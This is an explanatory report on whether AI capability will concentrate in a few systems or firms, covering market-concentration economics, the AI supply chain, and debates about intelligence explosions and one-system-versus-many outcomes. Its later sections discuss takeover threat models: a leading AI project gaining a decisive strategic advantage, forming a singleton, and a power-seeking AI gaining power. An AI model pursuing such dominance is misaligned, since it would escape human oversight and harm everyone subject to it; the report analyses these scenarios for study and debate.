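# Concentration of AI capability in a few large systems, and what a single dominant AI platform would mean for society

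## What it means for AI to be concentrated

Concentration of AI capability means that the most advanced AI is limited to a few systems or companies. Some people expect whole economies to depend on a few large AI systems, much as web search settled on Google. Others expect competition to last because dozens of companies now sell AI models. The stakes have grown with the number of users. More than a billion people use conversational AI every week, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026).

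Part of the disagreement comes from the word "concentration", which can mean that only a few systems are among the most capable, that few suppliers share the market, or that few people decide how the systems behave. Knowing how companies build and sell AI helps to tell these meanings apart.

### Foundation models and the AI stack

The AI systems discussed in this report run on foundation models. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term for models that are trained on broad data and can be adapted to a wide range of tasks. A foundation model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. During the main stage of training, the developer's software hides part of a text, has the model predict the missing part, and adjusts the weights when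 the prediction is wrong. The text itself supplies the right answers, so nobody has to label the examples by hand, and training can use billions or trillions of them. In a shorter stage afterwards, the developer rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The main training run takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

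Once a model is trained, the developer can copy the file containing its weights onto as many servers as it can pay for, and each copy can answer many people at once. One copy may behave as a travel agent and another as a programmer's assistant, mostly because of the instructions a product sends with each request, the software that connects the model to databases and the web, and sometimes a round of extra training on specialised data, called fine-tuning. In *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) give the example of a healthcare provider that fine-tunes OpenAI's GPT-4 on its own patient treatment records. The provider pays for the fine-tuning, which costs far less than the original training, and OpenAI does not have to collect medical records.

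AI models are distinct from the products built on them. ChatGPT, for example, is a product that combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat window, web access and filters. Other companies can use the same models through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests to the models for a fee based on use. A user of a bank's chatbot may not know whose model it runs on. Bommasani and colleagues pointed out early on that an improvement to a foundation model reaches every product built on it, and so does a flaw.

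Each AI answer depends on a series of suppliers that people in the industry call the AI stack. Its layers are chips, data centres and cloud services, models, applications, and the channels through which applications reach users, such as a phone's default settings. In its policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets*, the OECD, a group of mostly rich market economies, counts data as a separate layer and treats the channels as part of applications. The table follows that division.

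| Layer | What it supplies | Examples | How control could narrow, according to the OECD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and equipment | Processors that train and run models | Nvidia, TSMC, ASML | High fixed costs, long development times, few alternative suppliers |
| Cloud and data centres | Computing power for rent | Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud | Heavy investment, users' cost of switching, bundles |
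| Data | Text, images and human labelling | Scale AI, Mercor | Exclusive deals, and large user bases that keep producing more data |
| Foundation models | General capability | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Mistral | Cost of training, cumulative learning, selective access to the best models |
| Applications and channels | Finished products and the routes to users | ChatGPT, IBM Consulting Advantage | Default settings, lock-in, exclusive distribution |

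Some layers may be more concentrated than others, and many companies operate in more than one. Google, for example, rents out computing power, trains models and puts them into its own search engine. Economists call this vertical integration. Counting models alone can be misleading, because a developer with a dozen rivals may still depend on one chip maker, or on a cloud provider that competes with it.

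### Capability, supply and control

AI capability is concentrated when few systems can do what the best one can. By this measure, AI has become less concentrated. The OECD tracks the "economic frontier", the best performance available at each price. Over three years, the number of developers with a model on that frontier rose from two to eight. A model typically stays there for only a few months, which shows that no one has held the lead for long. But the frontier can include a cheap model of middling quality as well as an expensive one of the highest quality, so the eight developers do not necessarily have equally good top models.

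The market for AI can be concentrated even when several models are nearly equal. If phone makers all installed the same assistant as the default, most people might use it even if seven others were as good. The OECD brief lists default settings and exclusive distribution among the ways a single application could come to dominate.

Counting AI systems is a poor way to measure concentration of supply, because one company can sell many of them. In April 2026 the OECD counted 453 active language models from 47 developers, an average of nearly ten each. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives examples of general-purpose AI by type, and Google's products appear under nearly every type: Gemini 3 Pro for language, Gemini 2.5 Flash for images, Veo 3 for video, Gemini Robotics for robots and AlphaFold 3 for the structure of biological molecules. A customer who used all five would still have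 only one supplier, and a change in Google's prices or terms could affect every model they used.

The reverse also happens, when many sellers rent a single model. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, started from 36 model providers and searched news articles, press releases and company blogs month by month from November 2022. They used a language model to extract every relationship between organisations described in these documents. The resulting map covers about 9,700 organisations. Microsoft, IBM and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, are among those that have used OpenAI's models. IBM rented them when a client's application needed a larger model than IBM's own, and ByteDance got access through a licence with Microsoft's cloud service. The map has gaps because companies keep many deals private, and each entry describes a relationship as it stood when the document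 was published. Even so, it shows that competing brands that look independent to a shopper may share one model's mistakes and its developer's outages.

Concentration of control concerns who decides what the systems will and will not do. These people choose the training data, set the safeguards, and decide who gets access and when. The United Nations panel observes that many of these choices are made inside private firms, which produced 91 per cent of notable AI models in 2025. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, told CBS News he was "deeply uncomfortable" that so few companies and people make such decisions.

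The number of AI companies is only a rough guide to how many people make the decisions. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the document Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public that a special class of shares will let the founders largely run the company indefinitely, even with thousands of new shareholders. The founders and employees together can also overrule the Long Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company.

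Control can also be spread more widely than supply. When a developer releases an open-weight model, anyone can download its parameters, run it privately and retrain it. A single such model could be used throughout an economy while its developer had almost no say over its use, and the developer could not cut users off or stop them from removing the safeguards. The systems in use would still be similar, because they would all have started from the same weights.

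### Platforms, monopolies and singletons

A platform is a service that others build on or must pass through to reach users. A foundation model becomes one when other companies' products rely on its API. Its owner can then change the conditions for everyone who depends on it. *From open internet to open intelligence*, a 2026 commentary from the American think tank Brookings, reports that hundreds of applications faced costly rebuilding when OpenAI changed the access points for its GPT-3.5 model.

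A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve at lower cost than two or more could. Water pipes are the usual example, because a second set under the same street would double the cost and deliver no more water. Foundation models are somewhat similar. If two firms each spend a billion dollars to train equivalent models, society has paid twice for the same capability, when one firm could have trained a single model and copied it. Vipra and Korinek think the most capable models tend towards natural monopoly for this reason, though they also expect intense competition among models behind the frontier. A firm without rivals can keep the savings instead of lowering its prices.

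Market tipping occurs when an early lead makes it easier to pull further ahead, until a market with several rivals has only one or very few. This can happen through a data feedback loop, in which more users produce more data, which improves the product, which attracts more users. Tipping is harder where customers multi-home, or use several competing services at once, because a rival can then win business without persuading anyone to leave another service. A market can tip without being a natural monopoly, and the winning firm may not be the one with the lowest costs.

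The common yardstick for concentration of supply is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI. Take each firm's market share in per cent, square it, and add up the results:

$$\text{HHI} = \sum_i s_i^2$$

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures market concentration by adding the squares of firms' percentage market shares. Four firms with 25 per cent each give an index of 4 × 25² = 2,500. If one firm has 70 per cent and the other three have 10 per cent each, the index is 5,200, because squaring gives extra weight to large shares. A monopoly scores 10,000. United States competition agencies regard a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

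Measured concentration depends heavily on what one counts. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, computed the index for most layers of the AI stack. The values ran from about 1,150 for the use of models, based on a single service that routes requests to many providers, to 10,000 for the machines that print the most advanced chips, which only ASML makes. Grouping model developers by country instead of by firm raised their index from around 500 to more than 5,000. Brands that rent OpenAI's models count as separate firms in a tally of applications but as one in a tally of the underlying models. A high score also does not prove that a firm can exploit its customers. Akimitsu cites the economist Carl Shapiro's warning that a market may concentrate because efficient firms win customers, so one has to ask why the index rose.

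None of these terms describes political authority. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the word "singleton" for that. His *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its supremacy and to control major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. A company that sold all the world's AI but still paid taxes and obeyed the courts would be a monopolist, not a singleton. A democratic world republic would qualify as a singleton even if it used no AI. Bostrom thinks a singleton will more likely than not form eventually, and he does not assume that it would be oppressive. But he warns that "if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilization goes bad," since there would be no outside check on it.

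### From few systems to social harm

The worry about a dominant AI platform is really four claims joined together:

1. AI converges on a few systems.
2. Economies come to depend on those systems.
3. Whoever controls the systems gains unusual power over prices, access or politics.
4. Society suffers because so many people and institutions rely on the same thing.

Concentration does not always create dependence, and dependence does not always lead to abuse. A country might use only two AI models and depend on neither, if its firms could switch within a week or go back to working without AI. It might depend on one supplier as completely as a city depends on its water company, but be safe from abuse because a regulator sets the price. Even a well-governed supplier could do harm if every bank used its model to assess loans, because an applicant whom the model misjudged would be misjudged at every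 bank.

Dependence is perhaps the easiest of the four to assume without checking. Amodei's remark in an interview about companies that "will power so much of the economy" (Fortune, 2026) is a forecast. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) provides some evidence about the present by studying what companies disclose about AI in their annual reports. Of the reports from 2025, 98 named Microsoft as a supplier of AI, 47 named Google, 42 named Amazon and 38 named OpenAI. But only about a fifth of all the reports named any supplier, and a name reveals little about how hard that supplier would be to replace.

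Each claim rests on different kinds of evidence. For convergence, there are economic models of costs and entry, arguments about whether an AI that improves itself could leave its rivals behind, and market data, which can show how far the field of suppliers has narrowed but not where the narrowing will stop. Court records and field experiments on web search, the closest precedent, show why users stayed with one company, which is relevant to both convergence and power. Evidence of dependence comes from company disclosures and from outages and withdrawals of service, which reveal who had no substitute. Economic models can trace how a dominant supplier would affect prices and wages, while the case about political power rests largely on scenarios. Sameness is the easiest to study by experiment. Researchers can simulate many institutions that share a model and count how often the same person gets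 a bad outcome from all of them, as *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) did, or measure how one assistant shifts the opinions and writing of the people who use it. On breakdowns, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warned that a fault in one widely used model could disrupt finance and healthcare at the same time, and found little research on how to predict or prevent that.

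## Economic models of why AI markets may narrow to a few suppliers

Natural monopoly and tipping are two ways a market can narrow. Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, and Jai Vipra, a researcher at Cornell University, looked for signs of both in AI. When Vipra and Korinek wrote in September 2023 that the most capable models tended towards natural monopoly, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. A little over a year later, in *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) had to account for a market with many close rivals. The core of their argument still held, and it starts with the cost of making a model.

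### Why size pays

A developer pays for the main training run once, however many customers it has, and then pays a little for every answer. The computing power to train Google's Gemini Ultra cost about $130 million. In late 2024, OpenAI charged about $1 for 100,000 tokens (short pieces of words) generated by GPT-4o, which was probably close to what they cost to produce.

Spread over a million customers, $130 million comes to $130 each, but over 100 million customers it comes to $1.30. A developer with many customers can therefore undercut a smaller one whose model is just as good and still make money. Economists call this an economy of scale. Foundation models also have economies of scope, meaning that one firm can serve several markets more cheaply than separate firms could. The developer of a general model can recover the training cost from travellers, programmers and patients, while a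 company that trained a model only for travel would have to recover the cost from travellers. The travel company's disadvantage is smaller if it can manage with a small model, or can adapt an open-weight one and skip the main training run.

A newcomer also needs chips, data and skilled people, all of which are scarce. Only a few companies supply chips, and demand for them is high partly because researchers have found scaling laws, which are regular relationships between the computing power used to train a model and the model's quality. These laws make spending on bigger models less risky.

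Training data has become harder to get because many publishers now block the programs that collect text. According to a count that Korinek and Vipra cite, 79 per cent of US news sites blocked OpenAI's program. Companies that run email services, video sites or social networks hold large collections of data that they can keep to themselves. Developers can partly make up for missing data by having models generate more, but this takes more computing power, which is also scarce. Skilled researchers prefer to work where chips are plentiful, and a newcomer often has to pay extra to hire them away from the leading companies.

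These barriers are high but can be overcome. Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and within 17 months its Grok-2 model ranked among the top three. Korinek and Vipra take this as a sign that the frontier was open to anyone willing to spend enough. If so, the number of competitors depends on how many companies can expect to earn the money back.

### How many firms a market can carry

When the cost of a leading model rises, Korinek and Vipra reason, a market of a given size can support fewer developers. A rough calculation shows how quickly this can happen. Let R be the industry's yearly revenue, m the margin (the share of revenue left after paying to run the models for customers), and F the amount each firm must spend every year to stay at the frontier. If n equal firms split the market, each has mR/n left to pay for F. The largest number that can all break even is

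$$n = \frac{m \times R}{F}$$

rounded down to a whole number.

Suppose the margin is 50 per cent, revenue is $200 billion and staying at the frontier costs each firm $20 billion. The industry has $100 billion left after running costs, enough for five firms. If revenue triples to $600 billion while the cost of staying at the frontier rises tenfold to $200 billion, the industry has $300 billion left, enough for only one firm. Four of the five firms then have to leave, merge or stop competing at the frontier. Even the five-firm market would count as highly concentrated in the United States, because five equal shares give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of 2,000.

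These numbers are illustrative. In reality, both costs and revenue are growing, and Korinek and Vipra consider it unclear whether developers' investment needs or expected profits will rise faster.

In *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), the economist John Sutton distinguished costs that technology fixes from costs that firms choose. A salt producer needs a plant of a certain size, but spending more than that will not make its salt much more attractive. As the market grows, it has room for more plants. But where a firm can win customers by spending more on advertising or research, a larger market makes a larger budget worthwhile, and rivals have to match it or fall behind. Sutton called this spending endogenous sunk costs. It is endogenous because competition determines its size, and sunk because a firm cannot get the money back if it leaves. In such industries, the number of leading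 firms can stay small however large the market becomes.

Training looks like a cost of this type, since developers choose how much to spend and a better model attracts customers. If each firm has to spend a tenth of the industry's revenue to keep up, F is 0.1R, the revenue cancels out of the formula, and a 50 per cent margin supports five firms whether the market is worth $200 billion or $20 trillion. If competition pushes each firm's spending to a third of revenue, as in the $600 billion market, one firm remains. Growth in demand for AI would therefore not guarantee more suppliers. The argument weakens if extra spending stops producing noticeably better models, or customers stop caring about the difference.

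The formula also treats the margin as fixed, but it depends on how hard firms compete. Korinek and Vipra describe the market of late 2024 as close to Bertrand competition, in which firms with near-identical products undercut one another until the price only just covers the cost of serving one more customer. They cite a leaderboard on which people compare two models' answers to the same request. Based on its scores, users would prefer the top model's answer to the runner-up's only about 55 per cent of the time. The OECD's index of language model prices for a given quality fell by nearly 80 per cent between January 2024 and April 2026.

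If competition cut the margin in the $200 billion market from 50 to 20 per cent, five firms would each have $8 billion a year to cover a $20 billion cost. They could not all survive, because the total of $40 billion would cover the costs of only two. But two firms might charge more than five did, which would raise the margin and could allow a third to survive. The number of firms and the margin determine each other, so they have to be calculated together.

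Companies can lose money for years before the market reaches this balance. Korinek and Vipra recount that many firms entered digital platform markets in the early 2000s and bore heavy losses in the hope of winning the whole market. Most failed, and the one or few remaining began to earn monopoly profits. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that a crash like those of the railroad age could let dominant AI firms absorb their rivals. But the shake-out need not end in monopoly. *The AI Gold Rush* (2026), from the Spanish economic research foundation Funcas, compares the industry to cloud computing, where several companies can succeed if they can sustain enormous investment.

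Equal shares are another simplification. If one firm took 60 per cent of the $200 billion market at the original margin, it would have $60 billion to spend, three times what a firm needs to stay at the frontier. The remaining $40 billion would support two other firms, so the market would hold three instead of five, and the largest could use its surplus to raise the cost of keeping up.

Some companies do not need to recover their AI costs from AI sales. Meta, for example, gave away its Llama models while it made its money from advertising. A company like this can stay in a market that in theory cannot support another supplier, and its free model lowers other suppliers' margins.

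### Whether an early lead feeds on itself

Korinek and Vipra name four forces that helped earlier digital platforms gain a lead over their rivals: economies of scale and scope, network effects, data feedback loops and user inertia. AI clearly has economies of scale and scope. User inertia also applies to AI, because people tend to stay with a service they know even when a rival is slightly better.

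Network effects, which make a service more useful to each person as others join, are much weaker in AI. Someone who uses ChatGPT gains little directly when a neighbour signs up, whereas a telephone is useless if nobody else has one. The 2023 version of the paper predicted that network effects would grow as the models spread through the economy, but the revision plays them down.

The strength of the data feedback loop is harder to judge. Hagiu and Wright (2020), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, built a mathematical model of when data protects a leader. Two firms compete on price, period after period. A customer values firm i's product at

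$$s_i + f_i(N_i)$$

Here s is the product's value without any customer data, N is the number of periods the firm has served the market, and f is the value added by what the firm has learned from its customers' data. TheValue f rises with N and, in the basic version of the model, eventually levels off. All customers buy from whichever firm offers the better deal, and a firm may sell below cost now to gain data for later.

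Hagiu and Wright prove that a newcomer E beats an incumbent I if, and only if, the newcomer's basic product is better by at least a certain amount, $s_E - s_I \geq \Delta$. Their expression for this amount simplifies to

$$\Delta = (1-\delta)\sum_{j=0}^{\infty}\delta^{j}\left[f_I(N_I+j)-f_E(N_E+j)\right]$$

where δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight that firms give to the next period's money relative to this period's. The formula compares what each firm would add from data if it won every period from now on, and averages the gaps with more weight on the near future. Whichever firm wins once keeps winning, since every win adds to its data. But the winner need not be the incumbent.

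The incumbent's advantage, Δ, depends heavily on how soon extra data stops helping. Suppose data can add at most $10 to what a customer will pay per period, and δ is 0.9. The incumbent has already reached that limit and the newcomer has no data, so the incumbent starts $10 ahead. If a firm gains $8 of value from its first period of data and the other $2 from its second, the newcomer trails by $10, then by $2, then not at all, and Δ is about $1.20. If a firm gains only $1 per period, the newcomer needs ten periods to catch up, and Δ is about $4.10. A newcomer whose basic product is $2 better would therefore win in the first case but lose in the second.

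Hagiu and Wright's *Is knowledge power?* gives smart thermostats as an example of fast learning. A thermostat needs little data to match its owner's habits, and Nest, which sold the first ones, now faces strong rivals. Self-driving cars are closer to slow learning, because rare events such as dust storms matter a lot and a company needs a huge number of test miles to prepare for them.

Korinek and Vipra cite Gans's *Market Power in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) for the result that data can even favour the firm that is behind, if the returns to extra data fall quickly enough. A leader with little left to learn gains almost nothing from another customer's data, while a laggard gains a lot and can afford to charge less to win that customer. In Hagiu and Wright's model, the laggard overtakes the leader this way only if it also has a better basic product or gets more value out of data. Gans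 concludes that how long market power lasts will depend heavily on whether firms can trade data, which would let a newcomer catch up without first winning customers.

The feedback loop between user data and better models is probably modest for foundation models. Korinek and Vipra think that user data helps developers train better models but is not the main source of improvement. Such data may do more to keep existing customers than to win new ones. An assistant that has adapted to one person's habits is harder for that person to leave, but the adaptation doesn't make it better for anyone else. Hagiu and Wright show that when a product improves both for each user individually and for all users together, people have a reason to choose the firm they expect others to choose. Network effects can then arise even if the product is free and nothing formally stops users from leaving.

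The model does not predict how many AI suppliers will survive. In the model, all customers buy from a single firm in each period, so it shows which firm wins but not whether several could share the market. It excludes customers who use two or three assistants at once, as many do.

OpenAI's experience is a partial test of these ideas. In 2023 it had the best model and the most customers, but others still caught up. By November 2024, 20 months after GPT-4 came out, 16 labs had models that ranked above the original version. Korinek and Vipra now leave open whether one firm or many will supply AI to much of the world economy. They still see "a strong tendency toward concentration" and add a force that earlier platforms lacked, AI that helps its developer build the next model faster.

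Those 16 labs are weaker evidence of lasting competition than they may seem, because the original GPT-4 was an old model by then. The leaderboard's scoring formula implies that users would have preferred the best model of November 2024 to it about 71 per cent of the time. Many firms can surpass the previous year's best model even when only a few can afford to build the current best.

### Vertical integration

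Even if training costs allowed ten developers to compete, a company that controlled something they all needed could shut most of them out. Korinek and Vipra therefore treat vertical integration as a separate route to concentration. A developer can integrate upstream, with suppliers of chips, computing power or data, or downstream, with the makers of products that reach users.

In 2024, Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and was also developing competing models. Korinek and Vipra warned that it could use its leverage as an upstream supplier to "strangle" OpenAI. OpenAI is still a leading developer two years later, so a company that can shut out a partner will not necessarily do so. Data can give similar leverage. Google and Meta train models on material from YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and companies with large amounts of data increasingly stop outsiders from collecting it.

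Downstream, Google and Microsoft have built AI into their office software, so an independent developer has to persuade customers who already have an assistant to pay for a second one. A developer can also favour some business customers over others. For example, OpenAI gave the language-learning company Duolingo, the payments firm Stripe and the bank Morgan Stanley early access to GPT-4, which gave them a head start on their competitors.

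Companies can get much of the effect of a merger without one. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the founders of Inflection AI and most of its staff as part of a $650 million licensing deal. Korinek and Vipra suspect that a major reason for this deal, and for similar ones at Adept and Character.ai, was that the market could support fewer and fewer firms. In October 2024 OpenAI insisted that new investors, including the chip maker Nvidia, agree not to fund its rivals.

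Integration can also help customers. If a cloud company and a model developer each set prices 20 per cent above their costs, a service that costs $100 to provide sells for $144. A merged firm that added the 20 per cent only once would charge $120. The merged firm also avoids the risk that a partner will demand better terms once the firm has designed its systems around that partner's chips.

The OECD is more worried about future competition. An integrated firm can use bundles and lock-in to protect its own products even while model prices are falling, so low prices are poor evidence that newcomers will have a fair chance later.

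### Four possible markets

Much of this uncertainty is about how interchangeable models will become and how much money it will take to build a competitive one. *Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) combines these two factors into four scenarios. Gahntz is a senior fellow at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser.

| Scenario | Are models interchangeable? | Capital needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic AI | Yes | Low | Many companies reach the frontier, much as drug makers copy a medicine after its patent expires. Profits move to applications and distribution. |
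| Brent Crude AI | Yes | High | Models become a commodity like crude oil, and only giant companies can afford to produce them. Profits move to infrastructure. |
| Specialized Frontiers | Not in specialised fields | Low | General models are much alike, but firms with their own data from an industry keep a lasting lead in it. |
| Big AI | No | High | Each generation needs more chips, data and money than the last, and a few very large companies take the profits. |

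The scenarios map loosely onto the firm-count formula. Interchangeable models mean thin margins, and high capital needs mean high frontier costs. Brent Crude AI has both, which is the worst combination for a company that sells only models. It also most resembles the market Korinek and Vipra described in 2024, with its close rivals, low prices and rising costs. In Big AI, frontier costs are just as high, but the surviving companies can charge enough to cover them. Gahntz argues that only this scenario would justify the very high valuations of frontier developers.

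Gahntz advises governments not to bet on any one of the four scenarios, because each could leave some layer of the AI stack too concentrated. Suppliers of chips and computing power do well in all of them. Even the cheap and plentiful models of Generic AI would run on hardware and data centres owned by a few companies.

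## Arguments about whether advanced AI will be one system or many

The firm-count formula assumes that companies spending the same amount stay level. Korinek and Vipra noted that this assumption may fail once AI helps its developer build the next model, because the first company with such help could pull ahead of rivals with equal budgets. People have argued about this possibility since the 1960s. For most of that time no AI could do research, so they reasoned from definitions, history and simple models.

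### The research feedback loop

The mathematician I. J. Good made the classic version of the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, "provided that the machine is docile enough" to tell them how to control it.

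The argument gives a reason to think that improvement could continue without human designers. It leaves open how fast this would happen, and whether one machine or several would do it. Both depend on how much each improvement helps with the next. Let A be AI's ability to do AI research, and suppose that it grows at the rate

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = cA^{r}$$

where c is a constant and r is the strength of the feedback. If r is 1, ability doubles at regular intervals, say every 12 months. If r is 2, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The doublings then take 12, 6 and 3 months and so on, and the equation reaches infinity after 24 months. If r is 0.5, they stretch out to 12, 17 and 24 months.

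Suppose a rival starts from the same level a year later and gets no help. If r is 1, the leader stays exactly twice as able as the rival. If r is 2, then 23 months after the leader started, it has reached 24 times its starting ability and the rival has not yet doubled.

Growth with r above 1 is called hyperbolic. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) consider it possible in principle, but point out that frictions in finite systems typically slow growth long before it becomes infinite. AI researchers would still have to wait for experiments to finish and factories to make chips. They would also need a reliable way to grade work better than any human's, which nobody has yet.

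In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether an AI could improve itself very quickly, or "foom". Their blog posts appear in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Yudkowsky put most weight on what he called recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own work. A better computer helps an engineer without changing the engineer's brain, but an AI that improves its own design becomes a better designer.

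Bostrom describes how a group with a decisive lead in AI could make that lead permanent. It could use its technology to stop others from catching up, and later use surveillance to prevent challenges from within. The result would be a singleton. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom called the required lead a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough technological and other superiority to achieve complete world domination, though a group with this advantage might choose not to use it.

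A single AI project would need a very large lead to outcompete the rest of the world. In *Superintelligence 7*, a session of Katja Grace's (2014) online reading group on Bostrom's book, participants discussed an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become 10,000 times more productive to do so. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that even this would leave the team with a modest fraction of world output, since a billion dollars times 10,000 is $10 trillion. AI budgets have since grown, and a company starting with $100 billion would need only a hundredfold gain to reach the same $10 trillion. Christiano also thought that others were more likely to seize a dominant firm's assets than the firm was to seize theirs. He agreed with Bostrom that a very fast change could give someone a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised most of the world, but he saw little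 reason to treat AI as exceptional without such a change.

### Hanson's case for many small innovations

Hanson opened the debate by imagining a company called UberTool, which improves a set of tools, uses them to make even better ones, and keeps the results secret until it can dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

The nearest real example Hanson knew of was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build better tools for building tools, and in 1968 his team showed the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Yet the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson's explanation is that a few key insights are rarely enough to make a tool effective. It also needs thousands of small ones, which usually accumulate across a large community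 of builders and users.

Hanson then listed conditions that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead of the rest. The gap is wider when quality depends on a few crucial choices. Leaked information and shared standards narrow it, because rivals can copy what works. Trade also narrows it, because a winner that buys from other firms passes on some of its gains. Hanson thought the winners in farming and industry got less far ahead than the winner at the origin of life, which left no trace of any competitor. He thought this was mainly because information had come to leak much more easily.

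Yudkowsky accepted the list but thought that recursivity and cumulative advantage explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team did not. Hanson replied that he did not see why AIs would have more cumulative advantage than human teams with tools.

AI progress since then partly fits Hanson's picture. Genewein and colleagues report that the steady fall in the computing power needed for a given performance comes largely from many incremental changes, with only a few breakthroughs. But a leader could still pull far ahead, because an AI company, unlike Engelbart with his one team of people, can run thousands of copies of a capable model and may be able to produce the small insights in-house. One AI achievement of 2026 that Genewein and colleagues list is the conversion of a 500,000-line program to another programming language in under two weeks.

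Their list also shows how hard it is for one company to keep an ability to itself. It includes work on refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long computers need to solve certain logic problems, and systems from both OpenAI and Anthropic were able to do that work.

### What a three-month lead is worth

Suppose two companies make progress at the same pace, with one three months ahead. An "old month" is the amount of progress either company makes in a month without AI researchers. The leader then builds a model that makes its research ten times faster. The follower needs another three months to build an equivalent model. In that time the leader advances 30 old months and the follower advances 3, so the gap grows from 3 old months to 30.

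After that, both companies work at the faster pace and the gap stays at 30. The follower is still three months behind, but the companies now make ten times as much progress in that time.

The result changes if the follower can get the leader's tool sooner. If L is the original lead in months, k is the speed-up and d is the number of months before the follower has the tool, with d no longer than L, the final gap in old months is

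$$G = L + (k-1)d$$

| What the follower can do | Final gap in old months | Time to cover it at the new pace |
|---|---|---|
| Only build its own model | 30 | 3 months |
| Copy the tool after two months | 21 | 9 weeks |
| Copy the tool after one month | 12 | 5 weeks |
| Buy a weaker tool at once, with a fivefold speed-up | 6 | 18 days |
| Buy the same tool at once | 3 | 9 days |

With its weaker tool, the follower takes 18 days to build its own model that speeds up research tenfold. In that time, the leader makes as much progress as it used to make in six months. Imitation can have the same effect as a shorter delay, because a company that learns from a rival's publications or former staff which method worked can skip the dead ends.

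A leading AI company has to decide whether to sell its best AI model, a choice that the economic models leave out. Selling it earns money to pay for the next one, but also speeds up rivals' research. The company could compromise by selling a weaker model and keeping the best for its own researchers.

Bottlenecks also shrink the gap. If a fifth of research time goes to experiments that AI cannot speed up, a tenfold speed-up of the rest makes research only about 3.6 times faster overall, and a follower without help ends up 11 months behind at the old pace. The speed-up may also run out. Hanson observed that bursts of mutual improvement among tools usually end quickly. If this one ended after 30 months' worth of progress at the old pace, the leader would return to that pace just as the follower began its own burst. Three months later the gap would be back to three months, and the leader would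 have had only a few months to use its advantage.

Strong feedback instead widens the gap between the leader and the follower. If the leader's research became 100 times faster and the follower still got no help, a three-month lead would equal 25 years of progress at the old pace.

Whether any of these gaps is decisive depends on what the leader can do with it. *The free world must prevail*, a chapter of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024), uses the 1991 Gulf War to show the value of a 20-to-30-year lead in military technology. The American-led coalition destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war and lost 292 people. For a three-month gap to contain 20 years of progress, research would have to run 80 times faster. Weapons also have to be built and tested, and AI can speed up that work less than it can speed up software development.

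A lead of thirty-odd months in AI would be shorter than the United States' four-year lead over the Soviet Union in building an atomic bomb. The Soviet Union survived, and members of Grace's reading group disagreed about whether the United States could have used its monopoly to dominate the world. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* argues that a country two years behind would normally just have slightly worse AI, and that only an AI that improved itself without limit past some threshold would create a race with one winner. *The polarity problem* suggests comparing how quickly the first power-seeking AI gains power with how soon the next one arrives.

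*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues that one company could dominate without innovating faster than the rest of the world combined, which some people think it would have to do. In the paper's model, each project uses everyone's public innovations plus its own secret ones. Suppose a leader makes 12 discoveries a month, nine rivals make 10 each, and all of them publish half. The leader can use 57 discoveries, its own 12 plus 45 from its rivals, while each rival can use only 56. The leader gets further ahead every month even though it makes less than an eighth of all the discoveries.

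But one extra discovery on top of 56 is a slim advantage, and it lasts only while the rivals keep publishing. If the nine shared everything with one another and nothing with the leader, each could use 90 discoveries a month, compared with the leader's 12. Kokotajlo thought such a coalition would be hard to form because AI research relies on rare, talented people talking face to face.

Kokotajlo assumed that AI would resemble the Industrial Revolution but run 10 to 100 times faster, and that a 30-year lead in that era could have been decisive. He put the chance that a single project could gain a decisive advantage at 30 per cent or more. In one example, he mistakenly equated a six-month lead to 15 to 150 years of industrial-era progress. His multipliers give 5 to 50 years, and more than half of that range falls short of 30. In his later *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he called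 one of the original essay's key arguments "importantly flawed" for a different reason and offered an improved version.

### General intelligence in a network

The lead-time example assumes that one company's model has the crucial ability. In 2019 the engineer Eric Drexler proposed an alternative called Comprehensive AI Services. He argued that superintelligent abilities are more likely to come from many AI services that each do a limited task than from one all-purpose agent. The research feedback loop could then run through a market of services, with one proposing chip designs, another testing them and a third writing the software.

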